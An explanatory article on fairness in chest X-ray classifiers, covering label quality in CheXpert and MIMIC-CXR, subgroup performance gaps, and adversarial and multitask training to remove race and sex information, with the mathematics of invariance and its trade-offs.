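# Removing race and sex information from medical image classifiers by multitask and adversarial training

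## Race and sex in medical image classifiers, and how a disparity is measured

A medical image classifier is a program that estimates from an image, such as a chest X-ray, how likely a patient is to have a given disease. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, trained by adjusting millions of numbers (weights) to fit a large set of images with known diagnoses. Since about 2020, researchers have found that these networks often make different errors for different groups of patients, and that a network can predict a patient's race and sex from the image alone. One proposed remedy is to change the training so that the network no longer carries information about race or sex, in the hope that this will even out the errors across groups.

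Race and sex are protected attributes in this setting, patient characteristics on which care should not unjustly depend. A subgroup disparity, or gap, is a difference between patient groups in a stated measure of performance. The choice of measure matters because the same classifier can show a large gap on one measure and none on another.

### The parts of a classifier

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual design. A long series of layers, the shared network or backbone, transforms the image step by step into a list of numbers called the representation (or embedding). In DenseNet-121, the network that many chest X-ray studies use, this list has 1,024 entries. A final prediction layer then multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score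 between 0 and 1. If z is the representation, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score is

s = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

One backbone is usually used for many diseases. A network for 14 findings has 14 sets of weights, each applied to the same z. Another set of weights could be used to predict race or sex from z.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the weights that minimise the average prediction error over all patients. This average has no term for fairness, and a group with few patients contributes little to it. The trained classifier outputs a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a score counts as a positive result.

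### The image collections and their labels

Much of the evidence comes from two public collections of chest X-rays. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital in California, taken between 2002 and 2017. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) contains 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016.

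Of the scans of White, Asian and Black patients in CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues count 78% White, 15% Asian and 7% Black. The corresponding figures in MIMIC-CXR are 77%, 4% and 19%. Women account for 60% of the scans of Black patients in MIMIC-CXR but 43% of the scans of White patients, and Black patients are on average several years younger than White patients. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) report in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that 28% of patients in CheXpert and 15% in MIMIC-CXR have no recorded race.

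The labels for these hundreds of thousands of images come from the reports that radiologists wrote during routine care, not from radiologists labelling the images for research. Irvin and colleagues wrote a program that searches each report's summary for phrases naming any of 14 observations, then applies rules of grammar to each mention. "No evidence of pulmonary edema" yields a negative label, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" yields an uncertain one, and a finding that does not appear in the report is left blank. A "no finding" label means that the program found no disease mentioned as present or possible. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, applied this program and a similar one to the Boston reports.

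The programs label reports well, but the reports are a poor guide to the images. In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of the automatic labels with radiologists' judgements, using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive labels that are right (1 is perfect). The best version scored 0.93 against radiologists who read the reports, but none scored above 0.44 against radiologists who looked at the X-rays. The "no finding" label, on which much of the fairness research depends, was often wrong even about the report text. When a radiologist checked 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, only 38% of the program's "no finding" labels were right. That sample deliberately over-represented disease, so the error rate in the whole collection is probably lower.

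The accuracy of the labels is still in doubt. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists review a sample of labels from both collections and found substantial disagreement. In one example, the program had labelled an image as pneumonia although the report ruled it out. Researchers can therefore measure disparities on these collections only relative to the labels. If the labels are wrong more often for one group, they can create an apparent disparity where the classifier treats patients alike, or hide a real one.

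### Measures of performance and fairness

The true positive rate is the share of sick patients the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. In an invented example, a classifier screens 1,000 patients in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 160 of 200 | 70 of 100 | |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 | |
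| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Share of all patients flagged | 24% | 16% | 8 points |
| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 67% | 44% | 23 points |

The classifier detects 160 of the 200 sick patients in group A (80%) and 70 of the 100 in group B (70%), so its true positive rates differ by 10 percentage points. Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups, so this difference alone violates it. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, and here those rates differ by 8 percentage points.

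Demographic parity is an awkward standard for diagnosis because even a perfect classifier violates it when groups have different rates of disease. A perfect classifier would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B, which is a larger violation than the one in the table. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of the scans of White patients and 16% of the scans of Black patients are labeled with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), so a classifier that reproduced the labels exactly would miss demographic parity by 11 percentage points.

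Calibration and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) both evaluate a classifier's scores without applying a threshold. A classifier is calibrated if about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 are sick, and likewise for every other score. As a fairness criterion, calibration must hold in each group separately. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

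These standards conflict when disease is more common in one group than in another, because no imperfect classifier can then give both groups the same true positive rate, false positive rate and share of positive results that are correct. Anyone who reports a gap has to choose which of these to equalise, and the choice is partly ethical.

Gaps between small groups are hard to measure precisely. With only 200 and 100 sick patients, the 10-point gap in the example has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 21 points, which includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance. A gap can also shrink because results get worse. If the classifier found only 140 of the 200 sick patients in group A, the gap would fall to zero, but 20 more people would go undiagnosed. Closing a gap by worsening results for the better-served group, or for everyone, is called levelling down, and it can't be detected from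 the gap alone.

### Early audits of chest X-ray classifiers

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) made one of the first broad audits, *CheXclusion*. They trained DenseNet-121 separately on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and also on all three combined, and compared true positive rates across groups for each label. In MIMIC-CXR, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates averaged 22.6 percentage points across labels, ranging from 12 for "no finding" to 44 for pneumonia. Hispanic patients most often had the unfavorable rates and White patients the favorable ones. Gaps between the sexes were smaller, averaging 7 points in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert, and usually disadvantaged women.

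The racial figure is the distance between the extremes of six groups. One of these, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, supplied only 0.29% of the images, and an estimate from so few patients can easily fall at an extreme by chance. The audit also tested whether gaps follow a group's share of the cases. Most of the 33 correlations were positive, but only six were significant after correction for multiple testing. Because each correlation used at most about 14 labels, these results are weak evidence that a group's share of the cases does not matter, but they do count against under-representation as the full explanation.

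A year later, the same group studied a more specific harm, underdiagnosis. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) defined it as the false positive rate of the "no finding" label, which is the share of patients with a labelled disease whom the classifier classifies as "no finding". (A "positive" here means a healthy patient, the reverse of the usual sense.) In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates instead, although the estimate for the over-80s came from only 37 test images.

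Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. They took this as a sign that the classifiers selectively declare under-served patients healthy, since general unreliability would raise both kinds of error. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) audited a newer, large model that learns from images and text together, and found a similar pattern across groups in MIMIC-CXR. It also found a difference of about 20 points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

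### How one threshold can create a gap

Errors may move in opposite directions because both of the early audits applied the same threshold to every group. In an invented example with ten patients in each of two groups, every score in group B is 0.2 lower than its counterpart in group A.

| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
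| Group B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |

The classifier ranks patients equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.96 in each: the sick patient has the higher score in 24 of the 25 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. But at a threshold of 0.45, it detects four of five sick patients in group A and three of five in group B, with one false positive in A and none in B. Lowering the threshold for group B to 0.25 would remove both differences.

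Something similar happens with real images. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for all MIMIC-CXR patients and examined the "no finding" label. The AUROC was 0.85 for both White and Black patients. The true positive rate was 0.75 for White patients and 0.80 for Black patients, and the false positive rates were 0.19 and 0.25. The classifier therefore wrongly gave "no finding" to a quarter of the Black patients with a labelled disease and about a fifth of the White ones. After the researchers resampled the test patients to match the racial groups in age and disease prevalence, the false positive rates became 0.20 and 0.21. Much of this gap thus seems to reflect the makeup of the test set. For pleural effusion, however, a five-point gap in the true positive rate remained after resampling.

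A gap that comes from the choice of threshold still harms patients, since a good AUROC does not help a person wrongly sent home. But it suggests a different fix, which is to set a separate threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that this requires knowing each patient's group, that thresholds for small overlapping groups are unreliable, and that equalizing both error rates may mean deliberately worsening results for some patients.

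### Encoding, use and disparity

Interest in removing race information from the network itself stems largely from work by Gichoya and colleagues. They trained networks to predict self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one, from several kinds of scan. On chest X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data, the networks reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Radiologists are not known to be able to do this. The obvious explanations did not account for the networks' performance. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, disease labels gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

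The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. In a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks used shortcuts, which are correlations in the training data that have no valid clinical basis or will not hold elsewhere.

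Gichoya and colleagues state that they established no new disparities, but they combine their result with the earlier audits to suggest that models appear to use their ability to recognise race, producing different outcomes for different groups. This suggestion involves three claims, and the case for removal needs all of them. The first is that the representation z encodes the attribute, meaning that a new classifier fitted to z can predict it better than chance. The second is that the disease prediction uses the encoded attribute, so the score would change if that part of z changed. The third is that this use causes the gap between groups.

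A network can encode race without using it to predict disease. For example, a representation could have two entries, one that tracks fluid around the lungs (effusion) and one that tracks race. If the layer that predicts effusion gives the second entry a weight of zero, race never affects the disease score, even though a new classifier could predict race perfectly from the representation. Glocker and colleagues argue that being able to predict race from a disease network's representation is necessary, but not sufficient, for the network to be using race, and that a network whose disease prediction does not depend on the encoded race is potentially safe.

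A classifier can use race or sex without that use causing the gap between groups. In the ten-patient example, a classifier could close the gap by recognising group B patients and adding 0.2 to their scores. Removing the group information would then reopen the gap. A classifier that does not use race can still produce unequal errors if one group has less accurate labels, disease that is harder to see, or patients of different ages from the other group.

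Finding strong encoding of race or sex and large performance gaps between groups in the same network does not show that the encoding caused the gaps. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary CheXpert network with a foundation model that its developers had pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays for reuse in many tasks. The foundation model's representation differed more by sex and race, and classifiers built on it had larger gaps. But the two networks also had different training data, and the foundation model's classifiers were less accurate overall, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the encoding. An experiment that isolated it would have to change the network's use of race or sex, keep the patients, the labels and the rule for setting the threshold the same, and then count the missed patients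 in each group.

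## How auxiliary heads and adversarial penalties work

Researchers can change how strongly a network encodes race or sex by training it on a second task. They add an auxiliary head, an extra prediction layer that predicts the protected attribute from the same representation z that the disease head uses. Each head has a loss, a number that is high when the head assigns a low probability to the recorded label, which is the diagnosis for the disease head and the patient's group for the auxiliary head.

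### The objective

Training adjusts the disease head to lower the disease loss and the attribute head to lower the attribute loss. It adjusts the shared network, which feeds both heads, to lower a weighted sum:

L = L_disease + λ · L_attribute

A positive λ gives plain multitask training, which strengthens the encoding of the attribute in z. At λ = 0, training is ordinary because the attribute head has no influence on the shared network. A negative λ gives adversarial training, and the attribute head is called the adversary. The sum then falls when the attribute loss rises, so training pushes the information the head uses out of z. Most papers put the minus sign in the formula and report a positive λ, so their λ of 1 is −1 here.

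The attribute head learns to predict well in all three cases. If training rewarded the head for errors too, it could learn to label every Black patient White and vice versa. Its loss would be very high, but z would still fully encode race.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray networks at 25 values of λ, with age as the attribute. After ordinary training, a new layer fitted to the frozen representation predicted age with an average error of about 12 years. Large positive values of λ brought the error close to the 6.4 years of a network trained only to predict age. Large negative values brought it close to 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age for everyone.

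### One training step in numbers

A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. In an invented example, the shared network has two weights, the disease loss has gradient (0.4, 0.1), and the attribute loss has gradient (0.3, −0.2). Training updates the shared network using the disease gradient plus λ times the attribute gradient. The table shows the result of one step of size 0.1.

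| λ | Gradient for the shared network | Change in disease loss | Change in attribute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, −0.1) | −0.027 | −0.023 |
| 0 | (0.4, 0.1) | −0.017 | −0.010 |
| −0.5 | (0.25, 0.2) | −0.012 | −0.0035 |
| −1 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.007 | +0.003 |
| −3 | (−0.5, 0.7) | +0.013 | +0.029 |

At λ = −1, for example, the weights move by −0.01 and −0.03, so the disease loss changes by about 0.4 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × (−0.03) = −0.007.

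In this example, ordinary training makes the attribute easier to predict, even though its objective has no attribute term, because lowering the first weight helps both tasks. A mild penalty (λ = −0.5) slows this but doesn't stop it. At λ = −1, the attribute becomes harder to predict, but the disease loss falls less than half as much as in ordinary training. At λ = −3, the step makes the disease prediction worse.

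### Gradient reversal and alternating steps

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, developed the adversarial method for a problem unrelated to fairness. They had labelled images from one source, or domain, such as computer-generated digits, and unlabelled images from another, such as photographs of house numbers. They wanted a classifier trained on the labelled images to work on the unlabelled ones, so they looked for features that did not reveal which domain an image came from.

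The gradient reversal layer sits between the shared network and the attribute head. During prediction, it passes the shared network's output z to the head unchanged. During training, it multiplies the gradient coming back from the attribute head by a negative number before it reaches the shared network. A multiplier of −1, for example, turns (0.3, −0.2) into (−0.3, 0.2). The head's own gradient keeps its normal sign, so a single backward pass trains the head to predict the attribute and trains the shared network to make that prediction harder. The layer takes only a few extra lines of code in standard software.

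An untrained attribute head produces gradients that are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised the strength of the reversal gradually from 0 to 1. They set it to 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the share of training completed, so it reached 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. When they trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits over coloured backgrounds, reversal raised accuracy from 57% to 81%. A network trained on labelled images with coloured backgrounds reached 99%. The method failed when they trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers.

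A year later, Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the domain with a protected attribute. They trace the general idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and their immediate inspiration was domain adaptation. Their training is a min-max problem. The adversary is trained to predict the attribute from z as well as possible, and the shared network is trained to make the adversary's best achievable prediction as poor as possible. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the adversary to its optimum after every change to the shared network, which is too slow. Edwards and Storkey instead update the adversary on one batch of data and the shared network on the next, though they give no guarantee that this converges.

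One of Edwards and Storkey's two fairness tests used tabular data from about 100,000 US hospital records. The task was to predict readmission, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient was recorded as Caucasian. They measured the difference in positive prediction rates between the groups, so their target was demographic parity. At most trade-offs between accuracy and this difference, their method did better than an earlier one that sorted patients into "fair" clusters. In a separate experiment on images, they removed overlaid text from photographs of faces, and they named removing gender from a face as a harder problem for future work.

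### Hiding the group overall or within each diagnosis

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gave a fuller account of gradient reversal and introduced the method's usual name, DANN. In DANN, a single adversary receives z for all patients. Training aims for marginal invariance, meaning z has the same distribution in every group. Any classifier that uses only such a z satisfies demographic parity.

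Like demographic parity, this target conflicts with accurate diagnosis when groups have different rates of disease. Suppose z had a single entry, equal to 1 for scans with pleural effusion and 0 for the others. Because the effusion label is more common among White than Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, a scan with z = 1 would be more likely than average to come from a White patient. The adversary could therefore predict race from z better than chance, and the penalty would push the shared network to make z a less accurate indicator of effusion.

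*Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by giving each class its own adversary, a method now known as CDANN. In the example, z would be 1 for every effusion patient, so the adversary for that class could do no better than chance. CDANN aims for class-conditional invariance, meaning that among patients with the same diagnosis, z has the same distribution in every group. A classifier that predicts from such a z satisfies equalized odds. According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), an advantage of CDANN over DANN is that it does not assume that the image content determining the label is equally common in every domain.

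A class with few images gives its adversary little to learn from, and the adversary may memorise those images. Li and colleagues therefore add one more adversary, making three for a yes-or-no diagnosis. It receives images from all classes, weighted so that every class counts equally within each group. With the MIMIC-CXR effusion rates of 27% for White patients and 16% for Black patients, a scan with effusion would get a weight of about 1.9 if the patient is White and 3.1 if the patient is Black. A scan without effusion would get about 0.7 if the patient is White and 0.6 if the patient is Black. Scans with effusion would then carry half the total weight in each group.

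Li and colleagues compared CDANN with a single DANN-style adversary on rotated digits, photographs and drawings, each time testing on a domain left out of training. CDANN was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Gains of this size may depend on tuning. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks under one protocol, using a set of methods that included both of these, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the best published results. Both studies measured accuracy on new domains, so neither shows how the methods affect gaps between patient groups.

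### Adversaries that receive only the disease score

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) applied the adversary to the model's output instead of its internal representation. The adversary predicts the attribute from the disease score s, a single number. If it also receives the true label y, the score helps it only if the score contains information about the group that the diagnosis doesn't, so the choice of inputs determines the fairness criterion.

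| What the adversary receives | What the penalty targets | Criterion for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| z, all patients (DANN) | same distribution of z in every group | demographic parity |
| z, within each diagnosis (CDANN) | same distribution of z in every group, given the diagnosis | equalized odds |
| s | same distribution of s in every group | demographic parity |
| s and y | same distribution of s in every group, given the diagnosis | equalized odds |
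| s, sick patients only | same distribution of s in every group among the sick | equal true positive rates |

A network trained with an output-level adversary can still encode the attribute. If the disease layer ignores an entry of z that tracks race, DANN would still remove that entry, but an adversary on the score would not affect it. The network may also use the attribute to satisfy the penalty. In a small artificial dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary model that computed its score from 0.7u + 0.7r, where r is the group (0 or 1) and u is a measurement that tends to be higher in group 1. With an adversary for demographic parity, the model used 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. It subtracted group 1's average advantage, which it could do only because it had r as an input.

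Zhang and colleagues also changed the update rule. In the numerical example above, the step at λ = −0.5 still made the attribute easier to predict because the disease gradient pointed partly in that direction. Their rule first removes the part of the disease gradient that lies along the attribute gradient, which leaves about (0.17, 0.25), and then applies the penalty. With the same λ, the resulting gradient is (0.02, 0.35). To first order, one step raises the attribute loss by 0.0065 and still lowers the disease loss by 0.004.

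They tested the method on US census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the attribute and equalized odds as the target. Before adversarial training, the model missed 45% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. Afterwards, it missed 45% and 43%. The false positive rate rose from 2% to 6% for women and fell from 9% to 7% for men, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The method came close to its target, but nearly all of the narrowing among high earners came from missing more men, an effect known as levelling down.

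### Separating attribute features from disease features

Age and sex can be medically relevant, so removing them may reduce accuracy. To address this, *FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) removes the attributes from the image representation and then supplies them again in a controlled way. Training has two stages.

The first stage trains one network to predict age, sex and race, and another to predict disease. Two extra loss terms penalise overlap between the two networks' representations. One penalises any disease feature whose values across patients follow the main patterns in the attribute features. The other penalises covariance between the two sets of features. The second stage uses an adversary, as in DANN, to keep the attributes out of the disease representation while the rest of the model trains. A further module uses the patient's recorded age, sex and race to rescale and shift the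 image features before the final prediction.

The image representation is thus trained for marginal invariance, but the final score depends directly on the attributes. Each of the eight groups formed by age, sex and race also gets its own threshold, set where the true positive rate and true negative rate are closest. This brings the groups near equalized odds only if the model ranks patients about equally well in each.

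Gao and colleagues tested each method on four diseases in CheXpert, using group-specific thresholds. They first discarded training images to widen the differences in disease rates between groups. The gap below is the largest difference in true or false positive rate between any two of the eight groups, averaged over the four diseases.

| Method | AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.819 | 16.8 points |
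| Adversary on the representation | 0.791 | 15.4 points |
| Adversary on the score | 0.820 | 17.3 points |
| Overlap penalties alone | 0.788 | 16.2 points |
| Separate normalisation settings for each group | 0.826 | 14.1 points |
| FairREAD | 0.839 | 12.9 points |

FairREAD had the highest AUROC and the smallest gap, but the comparison doesn't show that removing the attributes was the reason. FairREAD receives each patient's age, sex and race at prediction time, while the ordinary network receives only the image. The other method that uses group membership at prediction time, through separate normalisation settings for each group, was second best on both measures. The three methods that only suppress the attributes changed the gap by less than 1.5 points in either direction, and two of them lowered the AUROC by about 0.03.

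The threshold rule mattered about as much as the training method. With the same trained FairREAD models, two other common rules for setting group thresholds gave gaps of 15.5 and 17.6 points, compared with 16.8 points for ordinary training under the original rule. The adversary did seem to contribute something, since switching it off for fractures made the gaps and the AUROC worse, although accuracy rose.

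In an external test on MIMIC-CXR, FairREAD reduced the gap from 30 to 17 points for pleural effusion and from 47 to 38 for an enlarged heart. The plain adversary on the representation reduced the enlarged-heart gap slightly more, to 36 points, but had a lower AUROC. Gaps this large would still be serious in a clinic.

Other researchers have also moved towards using group information openly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to outline structures in images from training outlines that are less accurate for one group. It uses gradient reversal as a standard baseline. Its own network learns a separate annotation style for each group, then applies the better-labelled group's style to everyone at prediction time.

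### What can go wrong in training

The penalty removes only the group information that the adversary can detect. Suppose z has two entries, and group A patients have (1, 1) or (−1, −1) while group B patients have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. A linear adversary trained with the usual loss ends up with zero weights and predicts at chance, so it sends no useful gradient to the shared network. An adversary with one more layer could multiply the entries and identify every patient's group. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may recover what a weaker one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

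A strong adversary causes a different problem. If it gives the correct group a probability of p, the gradient it passes to the shared network is proportional to 1 − p. An adversary that gives the correct group a probability of 99% therefore supplies only a fiftieth of the gradient of one that gives it 50%, and the shared network barely changes. Edwards and Storkey tried to balance the two by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above about 90% and the shared network's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes helped. Such limits need adjusting when groups differ in size. In CheXpert, an adversary that predicted "White" for every White, Asian or Black patient would be right for 78% of the scans without using any information from them.

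The classifier and the adversary can also fail to converge. Zhang and colleagues proved that their method reaches its fairness target if training converges, but the proof assumes loss functions of a simple shape that neural networks rarely have. Their models for equalized odds often ended up closer to demographic parity until they strengthened the penalty during training and reduced the step size. They report that poor settings made training diverge quickly.

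Developers also have to choose λ, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for such choices is incomplete. Ganin and Lempitsky looked for low error on the main task and high error for the adversary, but neither measures a disease classifier's performance gap between groups. Choosing λ by overall AUROC tends to favour values near zero, and choosing it by the gap alone can favour a model that performs badly for everyone.

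Scores that combine accuracy and fairness can also mislead. Edwards and Storkey select models by accuracy minus a multiple of the gap. For a disease that affects 5% of patients, a classifier that flags nobody is 95% accurate and has no gap, so it would score higher than one with 96% accuracy and a gap of 5 points. Gao and colleagues add the relative gain in accuracy to the relative reduction in the gap. On pneumonia, the overlap penalties alone got a positive score of 0.149, although the AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.715 and the gap shrank by less than half a point. The score was positive because accuracy had risen, and accuracy depends heavily on the threshold when most patients are healthy.

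Finally, the shared network can make the adversary fail by discarding information needed for diagnosis. Edwards and Storkey point out that no adversary can recover the attribute from a z that is the same for every patient. Only the disease loss prevents this outcome. In practice, the network is more likely to lose some of the diagnostic information, because the same image features can help to predict both disease and attribute. In FairREAD's fracture models, accuracy and AUROC generally fell as the adversarial weight increased. Brown and colleagues likewise found that reducing the encoding of age lowered overall performance on pleural effusion. They also advise checking that changing λ actually changes the encoding, since the random starting point of training sometimes had a large effect in their simulations.

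## What the mathematics says about removing group information

If adversarial training worked perfectly, no classifier could recover a patient's group from the representation z. Some consequences for patients would then provably follow, for any network and any disease. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) set out these consequences for medical images in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, drawing mostly on known results.

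### Marginal invariance and demographic parity

DANN aims for marginal invariance, the same distribution of z in every group a:

p(z | a) = p(z)

The disease score depends only on z, and the positive or negative result depends only on the score, so patients with the same z get the same result. If every value of z is equally common in both groups, so are positive results, which is demographic parity. The argument assumes that the disease head and the threshold do not depend on the group, so it does not cover FairREAD.

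Marginal invariance is also stricter than demographic parity. It requires equal shares of each group to score above every possible threshold, while parity at a threshold of 0.5 requires this only at 0.5.

The trouble starts when disease is more common in one group. If π_a is the prevalence in group a, then

p(z | a) = π_a · p(z | sick, a) + (1 − π_a) · p(z | healthy, a)

Suppose z has one distribution among sick patients and another among healthy patients, and neither depends on the group. The difference between groups A and B is then

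p(z | A) − p(z | B) = (π_A − π_B) · [p(z | sick) − p(z | healthy)]

If disease prevalence differs between two groups, a representation z that is useful for diagnosis can satisfy marginal invariance, meaning that it has the same overall distribution in both groups, only by representing sick patients, or healthy ones, differently in the two groups. If z represented sick patients the same way in both groups, and healthy patients too, its overall distributions could match only if z looked the same in sick and healthy patients, which would make it useless for diagnosis.

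The same holds for error rates. In the MIMIC-CXR test set of Glocker and colleagues, 27% of White patients' scans and 17% of Black patients' scans have a pleural effusion label. A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups would flag 36% of the White patients' scans and 30% of the Black patients'. One way to reach parity is to raise the false positive rate for Black patients to 27%, which breaks equalized odds. This is one reason Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing group information can create new bias.

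The conflict is worse for networks that predict many diseases at once. Petersen and colleagues simulated two groups with randomly chosen prevalences for each disease and predicted a patient's group from the true diagnoses alone. The prediction became more accurate as they included more diseases. If a network diagnosed all 14 chest X-ray findings correctly, its diagnoses would thus contain some information about race.

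### Class-conditional invariance, equalized odds and calibration

CDANN aims for class-conditional invariance, which applies the same condition within each diagnosis y:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y)

The earlier argument now applies to sick and healthy patients separately. Among sick patients, every group has the same rate of positive results, and the same is true among healthy patients. This property is called equalized odds. If disease prevalence differs between groups, the representation may still reveal group information when sick and healthy patients are pooled.

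The cost is calibration. Among patients in group a with score s, the odds of being sick are

π_a / (1 − π_a) × p(s | sick) / p(s | healthy)

Class-conditional invariance makes the last ratio equal across groups, so if prevalence differs between groups, the same score corresponds to different probabilities of disease. The odds of effusion before looking at the image are 0.37 for White patients and 0.20 for Black patients, a factor of about 1.8. If 30% of the White patients who score 0.3 have an effusion, 19% of the Black patients with that score do. This difference disappears only if the prevalences are equal or the score separates sick from healthy patients perfectly.

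Marginal invariance also rules out calibration in both groups, for a simpler reason. An invariant score has the same average in both groups, whereas calibration requires an average of 27% in one and 17% in the other.

Under equalized odds, positive results are also less reliable in the group with the lower prevalence. If the true positive rate were 80% and the false positive rate 20% in both groups, 60% of positive effusion results would be correct for White patients and 45% for Black patients. This is an instance of the conflict between fairness standards that *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) attributes to a 2017 proof by Chouldechova.

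Petersen and colleagues accept that equal error rates may be a worthwhile aim. They object that class-conditional invariance demands much more, because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups within each diagnosis. A developer can equalise error rates at one chosen threshold without matching the whole distribution.

### When disease is more severe in one group

Patients with the same diagnosis label can differ greatly. In an invented example based on a case from Petersen and colleagues, two groups each have ten sick patients. The disease is severe in eight of group A's patients and two of group B's, and mild in the rest. A representation that recorded severity accurately would violate class-conditional invariance, because its distribution among sick patients would differ between the groups.

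The network could remove group information from z by representing six of the eight mild cases in group B as severe. Patients with mild disease in group B would then often get higher scores than similar patients in group A. The network never receives the group as an input, so it would have to infer the group from the image to remove it from z. Alternatively, it could drop severity and give all 20 patients the same z. That would treat them alike, but the score could no longer show which patients are most urgent.

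Image quality creates a similar problem. Breast tissue or fat can obscure part of a scan, and a good classifier should be less confident about obscured scans. If these scans are more common in one group, invariance requires the network to remove the resulting difference in confidence between groups.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariance may require treating similar patients differently. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) supports this indirectly with a study of face photographs. They trained networks to predict one attribute, such as smiling, with a penalty on the demographic parity gap for a protected attribute, such as sex. For each of 72 pairs of attributes, they trained networks at 12 penalty strengths, then fitted a linear classifier to the final representation to predict the protected attribute. In 71 of the 72 pairs, this classifier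 tended to be more accurate when the penalty was stronger, and the trend was significant in 62. The networks came closer to parity by separating the groups and treating them differently.

That penalty acted on the output. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the same result in the final layer when a network is trained to hide the group in that layer, but they leave open whether it would appear in earlier layers. An adversary on z cannot rule this out, because its only input is z.

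The usual worry about encoded race is that two patients with the same disease might get different results because of their race. Petersen and colleagues point out that preventing this requires an invariant model, whose score would stay the same if only the patient's group changed. This is hard to define for X-rays, because changing a patient's sex would also change torso shape, organ size and sometimes the appearance of the disease, and someone would have to decide which of these changes may affect the score. Petersen and colleagues also suggest that some encoding could help patients if the network learned relevant physical differences as matters of degree instead of social categories, though they call this a highly idealised view. They see more promise in a mild penalty that removes only unnecessarily strong encoding.

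### The minimum error under demographic parity

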